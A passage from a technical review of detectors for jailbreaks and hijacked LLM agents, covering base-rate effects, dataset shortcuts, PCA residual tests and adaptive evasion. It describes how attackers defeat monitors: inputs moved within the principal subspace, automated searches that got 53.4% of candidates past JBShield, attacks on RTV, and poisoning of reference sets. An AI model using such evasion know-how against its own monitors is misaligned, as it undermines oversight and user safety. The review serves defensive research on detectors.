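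Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. The malware studies had far too few benign programs for this, and the main test of the *Learning to Detect* autoencoder had only 400 safe inputs.

### Rare attacks on AI agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the base-rate problem directly in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Agents are language models that act through tools such as email and payment services. The detectors look through the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that a prompt injection has hijacked it. Most are classifiers trained on labelled attacks rather than residual tests, but the base-rate problem affects them in the same way. In the eleven earlier evaluations that the paper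 audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share.

One of their own detectors, a logistic regression on an agent's behavior and which tools it called, had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

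The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions meant to be difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless traffic was ordinary sessions and 3.9% when it was hard negatives.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested the detector on unfamiliar tools. When they hid all the tool names and left the rest of each session unchanged, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for a neural network that read the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 74%. So even a classifier trained on both classes can flag harmless sessions as attacks when they contain an input that its training never covered. When some tool names were randomly replaced with an "unknown" marker during training, the network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, but the network still became worse at ranking attacks above harmless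 sessions.

### Learning the dataset instead of the harm

Researchers usually take harmful and harmless examples from different collections. The two sets therefore also differ in length, punctuation, topic and many other features, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell the sets apart.

In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training sessions but only 5% of attacked ones. A classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.999 there. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every successful attack and in no benign run. The same kind of classifier reached 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained and tested it on AgentDojo, but 0.520 when they trained it on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo.

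A monitor trained on neither benchmark did much better, reaching an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3 70B. It uses the language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Although it transfers well, its precision would still be only about 10% at a 2% attack rate, because benign cases would far outnumber attacks.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure in classifiers trained on a language model's activations. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unseen collections, depending on the model and training data. On the familiar collections, a simple classifier that counted words or short phrases did almost as well.

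Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the classifiers correctly classified 83% to 100% of the requests as harmless. This suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on phrasing.

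When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The classifiers' failure may therefore be due more to how they learned than to what the activations contain. In plots of the first two principal components, the harmful requests and their harmless versions lay close together, while prompts from other collections formed separate clusters. These plots leave out the residual, so harmful and harmless requests might still differ there. But if the residual also differs between collections, a one-class test will respond to that difference too.

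A detector trained only on harmless prompts can still respond to a prompt's style rather than its harmfulness. Suppose the training prompts and the harmless test prompts come from one collection, and the attacks from another. A detector that measures only distance from the first collection's style could get an AUROC near 1. If harmless prompts from a third collection had the same distribution of residuals as the attacks, the AUROC for separating them from the attacks would be 0.5. Llorente-Saguer's comparison of everyday instructions with AdvBench is open to this objection, particularly since AdvBench's wording is so uniform.

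### Controls for the source of the data

Matching harmful and harmless prompts by topic, length, language and phrasing, as in the bomb and bread questions, removes many of the shortcuts. For a residual test on jailbreaks, putting harmless requests through the same disguises as harmful ones would also help. If a cipher or a role-play story raises the residual equally for both, the detector is responding to the disguise rather than to harmful content. The designer should know this, though the detector may still be useful on a service where such disguises are rare.

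Matching cannot remove differences that nobody has thought of, so the test should also include sources that the detector has never seen. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes one version, in which researchers train on all but one type of jailbreak, test on the remaining type, and repeat this for each type. A one-class detector learns from harmless prompts, so holding out sources of those is more important. According to Abbasi and colleagues, a study by Fomin found that mixing all the sources together overstated the performance of malicious-prompt classifiers by 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUROC, compared with leaving one source out.

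If a detector fails on a new source, researchers should also train and test it within that source. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the detector learned the wrong thing or the features were too weak. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors reached AUROCs of 0.741 to 0.996 when trained within AgentDojo, so most of them had failed because what they learned elsewhere did not transfer.

Researchers should keep the threshold fixed throughout, because AUROC can stay high even when the threshold no longer works. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors converted the text of each step into a vector before classifying the session. When they held out whole domains, such as medicine or banking, its AUROC stayed above 0.90, but its false-positive rate at the fixed threshold rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains. In the other two, it caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of attacks. A residual test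 with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% could likewise flag hardly any English recipes but most Welsh ones, so researchers should report the rate separately for each kind of harmless prompt.

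## When the attacker chooses the transformation

Most of the detectors described so far faced attacks that were not designed to evade them. Llorente-Saguer, for example, did not test LatentBiopsy on prompts written to evade it. The third premise of the analogy concerns an adaptive attacker, who knows about the detector and chooses inputs with it in mind. When the subspace describes ordinary prompts, the premise holds only if this attacker cannot easily make a hostile prompt look ordinary.

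### Changes that leave the residual untouched

The residual test has a weakness that follows from its definition. Write the k kept eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U. The projection of a centred vector z is then UUᵀz, and the remainder is z − UUᵀz. Any vector inside the principal subspace has the form Uc, where c is a list of k numbers. After adding it to z, the remainder is

z + Uc − UUᵀ(z + Uc) = z − UUᵀz + (Uc − UUᵀUc) = z − UUᵀz

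The bracketed term is zero because the eigenvectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, which makes UᵀU the identity matrix. The residual is therefore the same for every c, however large. The whitened residual doesn't depend on c either, because it uses only the leftover coordinates.

The set of inputs the detector accepts therefore has no outer limit. In the three-dimensional example with two components, a threshold of 0.96 accepts every point within 0.98 of the plane of the first two axes, which is an infinite slab. Adding a T² threshold of 5.99 reduces the slab to an elliptical disc that extends 7.3 units from the mean along the first axis and 4.9 along the second. The added test also increases false alarms. If each test flags 5% of ordinary points, the two together flag almost 10%.

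Jidigam's malware score has the opposite blind spot. It measures distance within the subspace, so changes at right angles to the subspace don't affect the score. With one vector and files of 100,000 bytes, a file can change in 99,999 independent directions and keep the same score. But because the detector flags low scores, this produces false alarms rather than missed malware, as with the unrelated file that scored zero in the four-byte example.

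The region that passes the residual test is unbounded but can still be narrow. With 50 components and activations of 4,096 entries, an input can move freely in 50 directions but has to stay close to the reference set's mean in the other 4,046. The test cannot detect movement inside the subspace, but the algebra does not show that a harmful prompt can get there.

### What evasion requires

To evade the test, an attacker needs a harmful prompt whose activation falls in the accepted region, a way to find that prompt, and a model that still complies with it. For each of these, there is a reasonable argument that the attacker could not get it.

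Such a prompt may not exist, because attackers can control activations only through the tokens they choose. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, but their activations are isolated points, and there is no guarantee that a harmful one lies in the accepted region. This objection is much weaker for fluent reframing than for machine-searched strings. The accepted region has to contain nearly all ordinary prompts to avoid too many false alarms, so it probably already contains a request that an honest contestant in a hacking competition could have sent word for word.

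Even if the prompt exists, it may be hard to find. Replacing one token usually changes many coordinates of the activation, so an attacker can't directly add a chosen vector Uc by editing the prompt. But automated jailbreak searches already work despite this difficulty, which suggests that it makes evasion harder but not impossible.

The objection about compliance is that a prompt with an ordinary residual might also have lost its meaning, if the model needs the directions outside the subspace to understand the request. This would be a real obstacle for the attacker, but there is little reason to rely on it. Several results on activations suggested that much of the useful signal lies in directions where ordinary prompts vary a lot, and a residual test ignores those directions. If the detector reads only the last token at one layer, the model can also use information held at other tokens.

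The attacker needs a single prompt that meets all three conditions, which may be hard even if each condition is easy to meet separately. Apparently no one has tried the plain residual test on activations, even against ordinary jailbreaks, so the evidence has to come from related detectors.

### What the attacker can see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, which for a residual test would be the mean, the components and the threshold.

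An attacker using a commercial chatbot often has no access to the parameters but can partly observe the detector's verdicts by submitting a prompt, seeing whether the service blocks it, and trying another. The service can make these verdicts harder to infer by giving the same reply whether the detector flagged the prompt or the model itself refused. The attacker will still learn something from every prompt that succeeds.

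A detector should at least pass a zero-knowledge test. Most studies report results against standard jailbreaks, which show only that the detector meets this minimum.

### A PCA test for adversarial images

Image recognition offers a close precedent. An adversarial image contains small changes that a person hardly notices but that cause a classifier to mislabel it. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed detecting such images by their coordinates along the lowest-ranked principal components.

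They did not use the plain residual. They whitened each image and computed the variance of its last coordinates, starting from the 700th of 784 for MNIST (handwritten digits), the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and the 10,000th of 12,288 for Tiny-ImageNet. If the last m whitened coordinates are w₁, …, wₘ and their mean is w̄, this variance is

(w₁² + … + wₘ²)/m − w̄²

The sum in brackets is the whitened residual, so the statistic ranks images in nearly the same order as the residual does, unless the leftover coordinates have a mean far from zero.

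The detector's AUROC was 1.000 on all three collections against an attack that changes the image in one large step. Against one that takes many small steps, it was 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to create adversarial images with a typical variance, but failed for all of the MNIST digits and 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried.

They reported that every one-step MNIST attack had a variance more than ten billion standard deviations from the average for clean images, a figure that might have raised suspicion. Carlini and Wagner traced the MNIST result to the borders of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a frame whose edge pixels are almost always exactly zero, so the last 74 components, which mostly describe these pixels, account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation,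 so in a direction with a variance of 10⁻³⁰, changing a pixel by one brightness level out of 255 counts as a shift of about four trillion standard deviations.

The test had therefore detected a quirk of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, which has no such empty border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in the average size of each coordinate. They used a stronger attack than Hendrycks and Gimpel had, which may explain the earlier AUROC of 0.928. They also produced adversarial images that differed from the originals only in the leading components, and the test did not flag them, as expected from the invariance above.

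Another detector in their comparison, by Li and Li, is closer to a test on activations because it applied PCA to values inside the image network. It then used labelled attacks to train a classifier on the result. Li and Li had reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Against a stronger attack, it caught 62% on MNIST while flagging 37% of natural images, and 56% on CIFAR-10 while flagging 40%. This was a zero-knowledge test, and the detector had even been trained on examples of the attack.

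All ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined failed against an attacker with full knowledge, though some forced the attacker to make larger changes. The best one classified each image repeatedly with random variations in the network and checked whether the answers agreed. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out why and improved the attack, which then succeeded 98% of the time. A defender who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly robust detector. For the same reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel's unsuccessful attempt to evade their own test was weak evidence that it was robust.

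Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a detector on more than one dataset and against the strongest known attacks, including ones designed for that detector. They also ask researchers to report the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, since a useless detector can still have high accuracy. For a residual test on activations, I would also check which leftover directions produce the large scores, and whether they reflect the attack or merely something that never varied in the reference prompts, as the MNIST case suggests.

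The comparison with images is imperfect. A prompt writer has to swap whole tokens, which gives much coarser control than an image attacker has by adjusting every pixel slightly. But a jailbreak can be any text that gets a useful answer, while an adversarial image has to stay close to its original.

### Poisoning the reference set

An attacker may be able to change the detector instead of the input. PCA builds its subspace from the directions of highest variance, so anyone who can add examples to the reference set can influence which directions the detector ignores. Researchers demonstrated this on Lakhina and colleagues' network-traffic monitor, which learns normal patterns from past traffic.

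*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies an attacker who controls one entry point to the network. The attacker adds needless traffic, called chaff, to one route during the week when the monitor collects its training data, then floods that route the week after. On traffic from the Abilene network, the monitor missed 4% of these floods when trained on clean data. The miss rate doubled when chaff increased the traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, and rose to 24% when the increase was 10%. When the attacker increased the chaff gradually, by 5% a week, the monitor missed half of the floods after three weeks. Keeping more principal components did not help the monitor resist the attack.

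On some routes, the monitor was vulnerable to floods even without poisoning. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, found that traffic between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently had a small residual over 24 weeks, because the clean subspace already contained most of its direction. This is a practical case of the invariance, in which the attacker benefits from a direction that ordinary traffic happens to use heavily.

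In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence, which Nelson describes in detail, that chooses components by their median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of their variance. The MAD is the median distance of the data from their median. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a median of 3 and a MAD of 1. Replacing 100 with 1,000 leaves the MAD at 1 but increases the variance about a hundredfold, so a few extreme examples have far less influence on components chosen by MAD. The defence also sets its threshold with a Laplace distribution, because the residuals had heavier tails than a Gaussian. On clean data, it performed about as well as ordinary PCA. With 10% chaff, it deteriorated only slightly, while ordinary PCA became much worse.

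A jailbreak detector would face the same problem if its owner refitted it on recent user prompts. Removing flagged prompts first would not be enough, since gradual poisoning works by adding examples that the detector doesn't flag. JailDAM, which updates its list of concepts while in use, may have a similar weakness. A fixed, carefully vetted reference set avoids the problem, but it becomes outdated as people find new uses for the model.

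Robust PCA also has a drawback that matters more for prompts than for traffic. It protects the subspace by giving little weight to rare, extreme examples, whether or not an attacker planted them. It might therefore leave the Welsh direction out of the subspace even where ordinary PCA would keep it.

### JBShield and its proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar report that adaptive attackers in earlier studies defeated leading activation monitors for language models, including some based on Mahalanobis distance. Their own study tests JBShield, the detector that Farzam and colleagues used as a baseline for FrameShield.

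JBShield compares the last token's activation with two directions, each at a different layer. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Before measuring alignment, JBShield subtracts an average activation, using harmless prompts for the toxic direction and harmful prompts for the jailbreak direction. It flags a prompt only if both alignments exceed their thresholds. It needs about 90 examples for calibration, including 30 jailbreaks of the kind it is meant to detect.

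JBShield's developers had reported that, in some settings, no adaptive attack based on GCG succeeded. Derya and Sunar adapted an attack to JBShield on Llama-3-8B and tried it on 100 harmful requests. The search produced a candidate prompt for 88 of them, and 47 of those candidates (53.4%) both passed the detector and led to an unsafe answer. JBShield also has a component that alters the model's activations to restore its caution, and 30.7% of the candidates succeeded against it. Derya and Sunar blame the detector's rule of flagging a prompt only when both measurements are high, which lets a prompt pass if either one falls below its threshold.

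They propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which relies on the refusal direction. Earlier research had linked this direction to whether a model refuses.

1. At layers 18, 25 and 32, find the refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.
2. For a new prompt, compute the cosine of the angle between this direction and the activation, at each of the three layers and each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers.
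3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to the average for 100 harmless prompts, and likewise to the average for 100 plain harmful prompts.
4. Take the smaller distance, and flag the prompt if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the calibration prompts.

RTV therefore flags prompts that resemble neither group. It is designed to pass plain harmful requests, since the model should refuse them itself. It needs no jailbreaks for calibration.

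Unlike the residual, the Mahalanobis distance limits movement in every direction of the 15-dimensional space. But RTV keeps only one number from each activation of 4,096 entries, and many very different activations give the same number. If RTV is hard to evade despite this, the reason must be that those numbers are closely tied to the model's behaviour.

RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had created to defeat JBShield at the 5% threshold, and 81% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Derya and Sunar designed RTV after studying the traces that the same attack left in the activations, so these prompts were not an independent test.

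They then attacked RTV itself, giving the attacker full knowledge of its parameters. The better of two attacks succeeded on 7% of requests, after an average of 514.5 search steps instead of 39.6, about 13 times as many. The attacks made the model comply about 95% of the time but seldom also evaded the detector.

This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and seven successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The attacks were also all of one type, strings found by automated search. RTV missed 42% of the jailbreaks from PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, and 28% of those from AutoDAN, although nobody had adapted either attack to evade it. A determined attacker would presumably start by adapting one of these two methods.

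The explanation for the low figure is also doubtful. Derya and Sunar argue that weakening the model's refusal conflicts with the attacker's other aim, keeping the profile of a harmless prompt. But harmless prompts do not normally trigger refusal, so weakening it should make a prompt's profile more like theirs. The paper's formulas do not settle this, because by its definition harmful prompts should align with the refusal direction more than harmless ones do, yet its measurements show the opposite. Until someone resolves this, 7% is better read as the success rate of one particular attack than as a limit on what attackers can achieve.

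RTV caught every jailbreak in Zulu and every one encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text. But all the harmless test prompts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, so the test does not show whether RTV would flag a harmless question in Zulu as readily as a jailbreak.

### Combining different scores

A defender can use several detectors that measure different things. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggested this for images, arguing that an attacker can game any single narrow measure but may struggle against several at once. The simplest combination here would be the residual and T², which together measure deviation in every direction.

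How hard the system is to evade depends on how the defender combines the tests' verdicts. If the system flags an input only when it fails every test, as in JBShield, the attacker needs to pass only one. If the system flags an input that fails any test, the attacker has to pass them all, but harmless prompts are also more likely to be flagged.

Malware research provides some evidence for combining scores. Singh used a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to combine three scores, none of them based on PCA. One came from a hidden Markov model, one compared graphs of which opcodes follow one another, and one was borrowed from methods for breaking substitution ciphers. Singh padded malware with dead code from harmless programs and measured how well each score still worked. The table gives the AUROC for NGVCK variants, with the amount of padding as a percentage of the original malware's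 size.

| Padding | Hidden Markov model | Opcode graph | Substitution distance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.816 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.879 | 0.913 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| 120% | 0.900 | 0.781 | 0.874 | 0.959 |

The combined score was clearly more robust than any of its component scores. On six other malware families, it sometimes beat the best single score by more than it had on NGVCK, but at some padding levels it did worse than that score. For Smart HDD with 90% padding, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.745, compared with 0.845 for the substitution distance alone.

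The combined score may also have been tested under easier conditions than a real detector would face. For the Harebot family with 150% padding, the three separate AUROCs were 0.224, 0.305 and 0.668, yet the combination reached 0.900. A classifier can use a score with an AUROC far below 0.5 by reversing it, but only if it has learned from examples that the score ranks the wrong way round. Singh therefore probably retrained the classifier on malware with the same amount of padding as in the test, whereas a defender facing a new disguise would have no such examples.

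The padding was not designed in response to the combined score. Singh's results show that several scores together can withstand a disguise that weakens each of them. They do not show that the combination can withstand an attacker who studies it.

### Secrecy, cost and further checks

Keeping the detector's parameters secret offers limited protection. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks prepared without access to one trained detector could still succeed against it 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The subspace of a residual test may be especially easy to approximate, because two large samples of ordinary prompts should have similar leading components. An unusual reference set would be harder to guess but would represent real users' prompts less well.

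Changing the detector regularly may force attackers to repeat their work, but it does not fix a flawed design. Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with five different numbers of examples and reran their attack each time, and between 43.6% and 64.1% of the candidates succeeded. Random variation within the detector looks more promising, since Carlini and Wagner found it the hardest defence to defeat. On CIFAR-10, it made the changes needed to evade detection about five times as large, but they were still too small for a person to see.

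Making evasion take more work is a more modest and more realistic aim than preventing it. Its value depends on who the attacker is. Someone running an open model on their own hardware can run 13 times as many search steps if each step takes little compute, and can also switch the detector off. Derya and Sunar's successful attacks on RTV also took only 181 steps on average, because most of the effort went into requests that never succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 52% of the time. The attempts may not be independent, though, since Derya and Sunar think success depends largely on the request itself.

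An attacker who has to go through a commercial service is in a weaker position, because every failed attempt leaves a record. The service can look for accounts with an unusual number of flags, even if no single flag is convincing. It has to account for how many prompts each user sends, because at a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless user who sends 1,000 prompts will receive about ten flags.

The residual test could also be used alongside the model's own refusals and a check on its answers. It would need little extra computation, since the model already produces the activations. If one detector misses 42% of fluent jailbreaks and another misses 10%, about 4% would pass both, provided their errors are independent. But an adaptive attacker searches for prompts that both detectors miss, so the true figure could be considerably higher.
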